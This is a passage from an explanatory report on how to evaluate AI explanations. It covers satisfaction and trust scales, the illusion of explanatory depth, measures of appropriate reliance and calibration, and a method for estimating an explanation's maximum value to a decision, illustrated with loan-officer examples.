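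Hoffman and colleagues score such answers by breaking them into simple statements and comparing these with an expert's account. Suppose the expert's account of the credit model contains six statements and the auditor's contains five, three of which match. The auditor has covered 3/6 = 50% of the expert's account, and 3/5 = 60% of his statements match it. Both figures are necessary. They suggest measuring completeness by the percentage of the user's statements that also appear in the expert's account, but taken literally, this gives 100% to someone who writes only one correct statement. It also seems wise to check unmatched statements against the model, because the auditor may have noticed something the expert missed.

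Open tasks take a lot of work, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving them to a representative 10 to 12 participants. If the participants who give good descriptions also perform well, later studies can measure performance alone. They caution that this may not be the case. In earlier research they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and people could run a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. They therefore recommend using more than one method.

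Describing a system in a teach-back also helps people learn about it, so participants who do this before the quiz may score higher. The quiz should come first, or separate groups should do the two tasks.

### Satisfaction and trust scales

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues developed, measures how far people feel that they understand a system after someone has explained it to them. The version in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has eight statements, each with five possible answers from complete agreement to complete disagreement. In paraphrase, the draft statements include:

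- From this explanation, I understand how the tool works.
- The explanation is detailed enough.
- It is useful for what I am trying to do.
- It helps me judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

A loan officer can agree with the last statement in complete sincerity and still trust the tool in the wrong cases.

The scale's creators tested it in two ways. They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each statement was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and answers to the different statements were highly consistent. They also had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so most scales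 would probably have separated them from the good ones. Neither test compared satisfaction with what people could do after reading an explanation, which matters because Shymanski and colleagues found that even empty explanations can satisfy people.

The shortest trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues describe has two questions, on whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Others measure how reliable or correct its outputs seem to people. Most researchers use such a scale once, at the end of a study, but Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating it, because trust can collapse after one strange error and recover later. High trust isn't a good result in itself, since users should distrust a bad model.

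These scales can show that people liked one explanation more than another, or that their trust rose or fell during a study, but not that anyone understood the model or was right to trust it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this error the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Their participants rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a detailed, step-by-step account of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Average ratings fell once people had tried to explain the devices. The drop was larger for devices than for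 facts, procedures or the plots of films, so the participants weren't equally overconfident about everything.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a model's outputs. They ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowd workers, all non-technical users. Participants saw SHAP explanations of individual outputs in a spreadsheet-like display and had to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

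Local explanations seem likely to produce this illusion. Each chart is easy to read, and after a dozen of them the auditor may feel that he knows the model, although he has never had to say what it does with an applicant who has a good rating and a low salary. A researcher can check for this by asking him to rate his understanding before and after the quiz. If the rating drops, some of the drop could come from discouragement at hard questions, so a comparison group should take an equally hard quiz on another subject.

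### When the preferred explanation is worse

Even if people misjudge their understanding, they might still prefer the explanation that helps them most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the system had recognized.

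In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simpler substitute for the real one, in which they predicted what the system would decide. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves. The researchers kept the answers of 102 participants. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendations with explanations, and each worked with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
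|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy on the proxy task did not differ between the two kinds of explanation. On the real task, people were 15 percentage points better at overcoming the system's errors when they saw similar plates, yet most preferred the list of ingredients, trusted it more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%).

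The researchers found no significant difference overall between the two kinds of explanation. With a system that is right 75% of the time, the figures in the table work out at about 74% correct decisions with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. The preferred explanation led to worse decisions only when the system was wrong. Those cases may matter most to a bank, because they are the reason for having a loan officer.

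Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the results. People can't do the proxy task without studying the explanations, and those who did it found the ingredient lists more demanding. In the real task, they could accept the recommendation without that effort. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how closely anyone read the explanations. The reversal in preference also rests on modest majorities in two different groups. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

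They then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suggest that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and came from a very different population, but it is a reason not to ask people to think aloud in a study of how they normally use explanations.

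### What recent studies have found about ratings

Explanations usually get good ratings, even when it is unclear that they help. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a system that rates news articles as true or false with 406 crowd workers and journalists. One gave only the rating. Another added highlighted text and a readability score, and the third added a written explanation based on the work of human fact-checkers. Participants rated both versions with explanations as more useful and easier to understand than the one without, and rated the two about equally.

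The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Median accuracy was highest with the written explanations, but results also varied most from person to person. According to the paper's abstract, explanations did not consistently improve performance, but according to its results section, they improved it. The paper reports accuracy only in a chart. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because the researchers defined understandability as a property of the explanations, and it isn't obvious what people without explanations were rating.

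Readers may also rate an explanation highly because it is well written. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers to questions about loan and diabetes predictions. Some answers came from fixed templates and others from an OpenAI language model. On a five-point scale, experts rated the usefulness of the language model's answers at 4.19 and the template answers at 2.94, while laypeople rated them at 3.94 and 2.49 respectively. But experts considered the language model's answers less factually correct than the template answers (3.82 against 4.54), while laypeople saw no significant difference in correctness.

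The gap was widest for SHAP bar charts, because the language model sometimes misread which direction the bars pointed. Experts rated its accounts of these charts 2.35 for correctness and the templates 4.55, yet laypeople still preferred the language model's versions. If the bank chose explanations by asking applicants like Judith which ones they found useful, it could end up with fluent accounts that reverse what the chart shows. The correctness scores are uncertain, however, because the experts hardly agreed on them.

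Explanations can also help people trust better outputs more. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to search questions, one deliberately worse than the other. Without explanations, participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. With explanations, they did so in 165. Some participants had trusted the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

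This is a large change, but the explanations made the choice fairly easy. For example, participants read in one explanation that the worse answer had "no traceable origin". Six of the workers also supplied 60% of the comparisons. The study does show that researchers can make a trust rating informative by collecting it for outputs whose quality they already know.

### Do ratings ever predict performance?

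*The Persuasion Paradox*, an earlier version of a paper by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), described trust, confidence and perceived clarity as poor predictors of how well people perform with AI. The current version has a new title, and its abstract no longer makes that claim. The paper's three experiments had mixed results.

In one study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI system's answer, while their confidence barely changed (3.66 and 3.61 out of 5). When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%). This supports the original claim, although some of the extra confidence could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since no group did that without an explanation.

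In the other two experiments, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of help. One experiment used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the US law school admission test.

| Task | What came with the AI system's answer | Felt understanding (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities for each option | 4.21 | 4.54 | 60.5% |
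| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 4.10 | 3.95 | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Heatmap | 3.52 | 3.67 | 55.0% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by a language model | 4.40 | 4.45 | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by a human expert | 3.85 | 3.80 | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities for each option | 3.26 | 4.00 | 47.0% |

In both experiments, ratings of felt understanding put the three kinds of help in the same order as accuracy did. Trust ratings also matched that order for the puzzles, and for the logic questions they were highest for the kind of help that led to the highest accuracy. This is weak evidence that ratings predict accuracy, because each task had only three groups and the differences in accuracy on the puzzles were not statistically significant. But it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that ratings are poor predictors.

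Together with the meal experiment, these results suggest that ratings agree with performance only some of the time. Nobody can reliably predict when they will, so a bank that wants to know whether explanations improve its officers' decisions has to measure the decisions.

### When to collect ratings anyway

Ratings are useful when the feeling itself matters, as it does for adoption, since an explanation can't help a loan officer who refuses to use the system. Hoffman and colleagues cite the developers of early medical expert systems, who found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith, but they also warn that shallow explanations may be enough to get many people to adopt a system. Requests for more information are a useful sign too. In the fact-checking study, 20.3% of people without explanations asked for more detail on how the system reached its ratings, compared with 10.0% of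 those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who read written explanations.

The bank may also want to measure whether applicants feel it treated them fairly. Only Judith can report how she feels, and the feeling may affect whether she appeals, complains or applies again. The bank could ask whether she thinks it considered her circumstances and whether she knows how to correct a mistake in her file. It should analyze the answers of approved and refused applicants separately, because people who got the loan will probably think better of the process. Her answers are not evidence that the decision was fair, since a persuasive explanation of an unfair refusal might get excellent ratings.

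Ratings can also reveal a gap between how well people think they understand a model and how well they do on a quiz about it. A satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5 is hard to compare with a quiz score of 60%, so the researcher should ask people how many questions they expect to get right. Suppose auditors who read one explanation expect to answer 6 out of 10 questions correctly and do so, while auditors who read another expect 9 and also get 6. The two explanations look equal on quiz scores alone, but the auditors who expected 9 may sign off on the model, while those who expected 6 know they have more to find out about it.

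## Measuring whether people's trust matches the model's reliability

When a loan officer says she trusts the bank's model, she is describing an attitude. Researchers use the term "reliance" for her behavior, meaning whether she follows the model's recommendations. She may rely on a model she distrusts because she has 40 files to finish by noon, or trust it in general but overrule it on a particular loan. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence as reasons trust and reliance can differ.

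*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as a belief that a model will do something specific, such as rank applicants by their risk of default, combined with a willingness to bear the consequences if it doesn't. The trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's trustworthiness. For example, a loan officer's trust is warranted if she trusts the model because the people it flags usually do default, but not if she trusts it because the charts look professional, even if the model is excellent. One way to test whether trust is warranted is to change how reliable the model is and see whether trust changes too.

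### Stated trust and actual behavior

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, did this with 218 people, who each rated six job applicants with help from an algorithm. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how each qualification affected the score. When a score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction, so a careful reader could spot the error. For example, one chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant who was fluent in English.

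Participants trusted the accurate scores only slightly more than the inaccurate ones, with average trust ratings of 2.97 and 2.53 out of 5. Their own ratings were about 15 points away from the accurate scores and 27 points away from the inaccurate ones. The charts had almost no correlation with stated trust (−0.04), but the ratings of people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores. This last result is from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. Still, a researcher who had collected only trust ratings would have concluded that the charts made no difference.

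In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After five practice cases with a model's predictions and SHAP charts, they were shown 20 new mushrooms. For each, they could classify it themselves or hand the decision to the model without seeing its prediction. A correct answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group.

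Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions to the model. The model got about 20% of those wrong, while participants got about 45% of their own wrong. If these error rates held in both groups, delegating gained about 10 points per decision in the group that lost 10 points per error, compared with about 4 for answering alone. In the group that lost 25 points per error, delegating gained about 7 points and answering alone lost about 3. Yet by the end, most participants said they tended to trust the model. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that stated trust and trusting behavior are fundamentally different. But they didn't test the difference directly, and trust ratings and the share of decisions delegated are on different scales. Some participants may also have trusted the model but wanted to try for themselves.

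Stated trust partly predicts behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

If the model recommends refusing an applicant and the officer refuses, her behavior doesn't show whether she followed the model or would have refused anyway. The usual solution, which comes from research on human advisers, is to have participants answer alone, see the model's advice, and then answer again.

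Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use this procedure to define two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both rates exclude cases where the person's first answer agrees with the advice.

switching rate = (cases where the person switched to the right advice) / (cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right)

holding-firm rate = (cases where the person kept the right answer) / (cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong)

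They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A perfect score is 100% on both, which is unrealistic because some of a model's errors are random and people have no cue for spotting them.

Researchers use different labels for the same behavior. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person who starts with a wrong answer and takes the right advice shows "correct AI reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. Reporting what people did in each kind of case is safer than giving only a label. Questions with more than two options add a case where the person and the model choose different wrong answers. For its law school admission questions, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts taking the advice in this case as overreliance, because switching gains nothing.

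Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the model was right on half of them. LIME highlights raised the switching rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, a change right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The holding-firm rate fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that people weren't simply following the model more often, since that would have significantly reduced the holding-firm rate.

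This conclusion is too strong. The study's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in holding firm that runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. The study therefore can't rule out a fall of 9 points, which would match the rise in switching.

A better test is to compare how much explanations change people's rate of following the model when its advice is right and when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this test and finds no measurable difference between the two cases. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers warn against taking the overall gain as a sign that people had become better at recognizing wrong advice.

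### More correct answers without better judgment

Suppose loan officers disagree with the model on 80 applications. The decision is yes or no, so one side is right each time. In this invented example, explanations have the following effect:

| | Cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 50 | 30 switch (60%) | 40 switch (80%) |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 30 | 18 hold firm (60%) | 12 hold firm (40%) |
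| Correct final answers | 80 | 48 | 52 |

The officers gain 10 correct answers and lose 6, a net gain of 4. But they have only become more compliant. Without explanations, they switched in 60% of the cases where the advice was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. With explanations, the rates were 80% and 60%. Both rose by 20 points, so the difference between them stayed the same.

Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if the person and the model together do better than either would alone. On these 80 cases, the model alone would get 50 right and the officers alone 30. With the model's help but no explanations, the officers get 48 right and fail this test. With explanations, they get 52 right and pass, just by deferring to the model more.

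Suppose the model is less accurate, so that its advice is right in 30 of the 80 disagreements and wrong in 50. If the percentages in the table stay the same, the explanations raise the number of helpful switches from 18 to 24 but lower the number of right answers that officers keep from 30 to 20. The total number of right answers falls from 48 to 44, so the explanations now do harm even though their effect on officers' behavior is the same.

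When both switching rates rise equally, decisions improve only if the model is right in more of the disagreements than the person is. For yes-or-no decisions, this means the model must be more accurate than the person working alone, because the cases where they agree add equally to both scores. An equal rise can therefore make officers who are right 75% of the time less accurate if the model is right 65% of the time.

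*To Rely or Not to Rely?* combines the two rates by dividing the share of right advice that people take by the share of wrong advice that they take. In the first example, this ratio falls from 1.5 (60/40) to 1.33 (80/60), so the extra compliance doesn't improve the score. However, an officer who takes 10% of the right advice and 2% of the wrong advice gets a ratio of 5, even though she ignores 90% of the right advice, so researchers should report the two rates as well.

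Schoeffer and colleagues show that when people see the advice from the start, very different patterns of reliance can produce the same accuracy. In one of their hypothetical examples, the model is right on 70 of every 100 cases, and people who follow it half the time at random get 50 right. Two different explanations each raise this to 60. With the first, people follow only 30 recommendations, all of them correct, and override every one of the model's errors. With the second, they follow 90 recommendations and the 10 they override are all correct, so they would have done better to follow the model every time.

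A useful comparison is the accuracy expected from people who can't tell right advice from wrong at all:

expected accuracy = (1 − m) + (2m − 1) × a

Here m is the share of the model's recommendations that are correct, and a is the share that people follow. If m is 70% and people follow 90% of the recommendations, choosing at random which ones to follow would make them right 66% of the time on average. A group that is right only 60% of the time is therefore choosing its overrides worse than chance. Schoeffer and colleagues consider only models that are right more than half the time. Below 50%, 2m − 1 is negative, so following more recommendations at random lowers accuracy.

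### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but this means judging people with hindsight. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases like Judith's. An officer who follows its advice in her case has chosen sensibly, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right, given everything in the file.

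1. In every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker sides with whichever answer is more likely to be right. This gives the best achievable score.
2. A second ideal decision-maker has to side with the model exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the cases. She picks those where the model has the greatest advantage.
3. The difference between these two scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the model too much or too little overall.
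4. The difference between the second score and the real person's is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

In the first loan example, suppose 40 of the 80 files contain complete bank records and the model is right on 36 of them. The other 40 have gaps, and the model is right on only 14. The ideal decision-maker follows the model when the records are complete and decides against it when they have gaps, getting 36 + 26 = 62 right.

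| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Times the officers side with the model | 42 | 58 |
| Correct answers | 48 | 52 |
| Best possible when siding with the model that often | 61.4 | 56.6 |
| Reliance loss | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Discrimination loss | 13.4 | 4.6 |

Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the most that combining the two sources could add. Here, the best combination would get 62 right and always following the model would get 50, so the divisor is 62 − 50 = 12.

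Without explanations, the officers follow the model about as often as they should, but they follow it on the wrong files. Telling them to trust it a little less would barely help, while pointing out the gaps in the records could help a lot.

The fall in discrimination loss from 13.4 to 4.6 is misleading, since the officers are still only 20 points more likely to switch when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Someone who sides with the model more often has less opportunity to pick the wrong cases, and someone who always sides with it has no discrimination loss. It is best to compare this loss only between groups that follow the model about equally often.

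The method changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI advice on law school admission questions and found no significant benefit from explanations. They suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the model's advice too often, but that this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

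The same reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged hotel reviews with help from a model that was much better at the task than they were. Whichever kind of explanation they received, people would have done better by always following the model, so there was little for human judgment to add. Telling people how accurate the model was led to about the same reliance loss as showing them heatmaps, but a smaller discrimination loss.

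Like mutual information, the best achievable score is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues' main analysis overestimates it, but they report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

Researchers can also ask people how likely each output is to be correct. Someone's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the outputs she rates at 80% are correct 80% of the time. A common measure groups the cases by stated confidence:

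calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |stated confidence − share correct|

Suppose three officers each assess 100 recommendations from a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Officer | Stated confidence | Share correct | Calibration error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% on 40 cases, 60% on 60 | 70% in both groups | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Ben | 70% on every case | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
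| Carla | 90% on 50 cases, 50% on 50 | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.17 |

Anna's average confidence of 72% is close to the model's 70% accuracy, but the average hides her errors because she is too confident about some cases and not confident enough about others. Ben is perfectly calibrated, but only Carla can tell which recommendations to question. The last column shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and both good calibration and the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones lower the score.

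Ben's problem appeared in an early study of confidence scores, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Showing people a model's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. According to the summary in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people couldn't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones within the same band of confidence. An officer who knows that a recommendation has a 70% chance of being right still needs more information to improve on it.

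A language model's explanations can make people overconfident in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the models' accuracy when answers came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, even though the answers were no more accurate. If a model is right 70% of the time and a longer explanation raises a person's average confidence from 72% to 82%, that person overestimates the model's accuracy by 12 points instead of 2. A study that compares two kinds of explanation should therefore keep their lengths similar, or it may measure the effect of length instead.

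*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers to general-knowledge questions, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Inconsistencies can therefore be a useful warning, which developers may remove if they polish explanations until they always sound coherent. Studies of sources or inconsistencies need to report reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, because a fall in reliance on incorrect answers shows better judgment only if reliance on correct answers doesn't fall by as much.

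### The problem with asking for an answer first

Both switching rates require people to answer before they see the model's recommendation, which many people never do in real life. A loan officer, for example, often sees the recommendation as soon as she opens a file. If she has to commit to an answer first in a study, she has already thought about the case and may be reluctant to change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why their participants so seldom switched to correct advice. Asking for an answer first may also make overreliance look rarer than it would be at the bank.

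The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether people make their own prediction before seeing the model's. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's weights corrected its errors better when they had given their own estimate first. But Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Accuracy did not clearly differ between people who saw the model's recommendation along with the case and people who made a prediction before seeing it. The two groups could still have relied on the model differently, since very different patterns of reliance can produce the same accuracy.

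Researchers can instead compare people who see the advice from the start with a separate group that never sees it. Suppose 60% of officers who see a wrong recommendation agree with it, while 40% of officers without a recommendation make the same mistake. The wrong advice then raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. However, the researchers can't tell which officers it misled, or how many. It might have misled 20 in every 100, or misled 25 and prompted another 5 to avoid a mistake they would have made alone.

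Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on unaided human answers and using it to estimate what each person would have said first. This avoids interrupting people to ask for a first answer, but the switching rates are only as accurate as the estimates. Delegation, as in the mushroom experiment, also requires no first answer. But people delegate without seeing the model's prediction or an explanation of it, so this design can't be used to test whether an explanation helps them judge a particular case.

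The safest choice for the bank is probably to run both designs, each with and without explanations. If the explanations reduce overreliance only among officers who answered before seeing the recommendation, the bank shouldn't expect that benefit unless it changes its screens to ask for an answer first.

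## Estimating the most an explanation could improve a decision

Before the bank pays for an experiment on its officers' decisions, it should estimate how much an explanation could improve them. Suppose officers who see the model's recommendation already make the best possible decision on 98% of files. An experiment would then probably find no benefit even from a perfect explanation, so a null result would not count against the explanation being tested.

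In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues propose using past cases to estimate the most an explanation could improve a decision. The calculation requires records of each case's file and outcome. One of its three quantities also requires people's unaided decisions, and only the last requires an experiment with explanations.

### Three values of an explanation

The method starts by specifying the decision. For the loan officer, the state s is whether Judith will repay, the action a is to lend or refuse, and the payoff u(a, s) is the value of each action in each state. Past cases supply the probabilities, including how often each state occurs with each kind of file.

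The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows all these probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If she sees nothing about the individual case, the best she can do is take the same action every time:

R(∅) = max over a of Σ p(s) u(a, s)

If she sees some information, V, she can choose a different action for each value, v, that it takes:

R(V) = Σ p(v) × [max over a of Σ p(s | v) u(a, s)]

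R(V) is never lower than R(∅), because she can always ignore V. It is also the highest average payoff that anyone could expect with only that information. Guo and colleagues use these scores to define three values, where X is the case file and H is the decision a person makes without help:

- The theoretical value is what the file is worth to an ideal decision-maker who would otherwise know only the overall probabilities: R(X) − R(∅).
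- The human-complementary value is what the file is worth to an ideal decision-maker who already knows what the person decided: R(H, X) − R(H).
- The behavioral value is the improvement in real people's average payoff, B, when they get the explanation: B(with) − B(without).

The first two formulas don't include the explanation. An ideal reader who has the whole file gains nothing from an explanation computed from it, so Guo and colleagues measure the value of the file instead. They assume that an explanation can at best help people use the information already there. The first two values are therefore the same for every explanation of a given model. The bank can use them to decide that a task isn't worth an experiment, but not to choose which explanation to test.

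### A loan decision worked by hand

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000, a default costs it $2,000 and a refusal earns nothing. Each applicant's file shows only whether their income is steady or irregular. The bank has records of 100 past applicants, including what an officer would have decided without help. It also knows how all 100 turned out, which is rare in practice.

| Income | Officer's unaided decision | Repay | Default | Payoff from lending to the whole group |
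|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Lend | 36 | 4 | $28,000 |
| Steady | Refuse | 9 | 1 | $7,000 |
| Irregular | Lend | 10 | 10 | −$10,000 |
| Irregular | Refuse | 15 | 15 | −$15,000 |

Dividing each count by 100 gives its probability. The ideal decision-maker's scores follow from the last column:

1. Without any information, she compares lending to everyone ($10,000 in total) with refusing everyone (nothing). She lends to everyone, so R(∅) is $100 per applicant.
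2. With the file, she lends to the 50 people with steady incomes and refuses the rest. This earns $35,000, so R(X) is $350.
3. If she knows only the officer's decisions, she follows them. The groups that the officer would lend to earn $28,000 − $10,000 = $18,000, so R(H) is $180. Reversing the officer's refusals would lose $8,000.
4. With both, she still lends to everyone with a steady income and nobody else, so R(H, X) is $350.

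The theoretical value is $350 − $100 = $250 per applicant. The human-complementary value is lower, $350 − $180 = $170, because the officer already uses some of what the file contains.

Measuring the behavioral value requires an experiment. Suppose all the officers see the file and the model's recommendation, and half also see an explanation. A loan to someone with a steady income earns $700 on average, and one to someone with an irregular income loses $500.

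| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to the 50 people with steady incomes | 40 | 45 |
| Loans to the 50 people with irregular incomes | 16 | 13 |
| Average payoff per applicant | $200 | $250 |

The behavioral value is $50. Without explanations, the officers scored $150 below the best achievable score of $350, so the explanations closed a third of the gap.

This gap, R(X) − B(without), is the most an explanation could actually add, and it can be larger than the theoretical value. If the officers had lent to only 20 people with steady incomes and to 40 with irregular ones, they would have lost $60 per applicant, which is worse than lending to everyone without opening a file. An explanation could then have gained the bank up to $410 per applicant. Guo and colleagues point out that the behavioral value can exceed the theoretical one in this way. The behavioral value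 can also be negative, unlike the other two values, because an explanation can make people's decisions worse.

A file can also be informative and have no value for the decision. Suppose 40 of the 50 people with irregular incomes repay, instead of 25. The file still helps to predict who will repay, since 80% of this group do, against 90% of the others. But lending to the irregular group now earns $20,000, so the best policy is to lend to everyone whatever the file shows, and the file's theoretical value is zero. If the officers already lend to nearly everyone, the bank could learn almost nothing about its explanations from an experiment on this task.

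### Estimates for house prices and biopsies

For realistic decisions, the same calculation needs data and a statistical model. In the 2025 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues applied it to estimating house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. Knowing these features reduced the ideal decision-maker's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When she also knew a person's guess, the features reduced her error by only 9 points, so people's guesses had already captured more than half of what the features could contribute.

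The 2026 revision includes the decision whether to biopsy a patient who may have heart disease. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and not doing a biopsy gets a fixed score. The records came from a large collection of chest X-rays, and blood tests determined who had the disease. Guo and colleagues estimated a possible gain of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. That gain seems large enough to justify an experiment.

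However, Guo and colleagues simulated these biopsy decisions instead of collecting them from doctors. They used a rule-based classifier whose inputs were findings from radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Radiologists may notice things in an image that they leave out of the report. Any estimate of what the images could add to doctors' judgment therefore depends on how well the simulated decisions represent real ones.

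### Two experiments with different amounts of room

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed two well-known experiments that seem to disagree about whether explanations help.

In the first study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews after three training examples. Some saw only the review, some also saw the answer of a linear model that was right 87% of the time, and some saw the model's answer with an explanation. One explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. Another showed two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake.

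| What people saw with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The model's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Both explanations improved accuracy considerably, but so did a single sentence about the model's accuracy.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues listed earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations had improved people's decisions but the AI system did better alone than with a person involved. For their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants classified 50 reviews, of either beer or books, as positive or negative, or answered 20 law school admission questions. The model was right on 84% of the reviews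 and 65% of the questions. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the questions.

About 100 people took part in each condition. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is a stricter comparison than the answer alone, and the other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlights for the model's answer, highlights for both possible answers, or an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the model was unsure. Some highlights came from LIME and others from a member of the research team. For the admission questions, the explanations were short written arguments based on a test preparation book.

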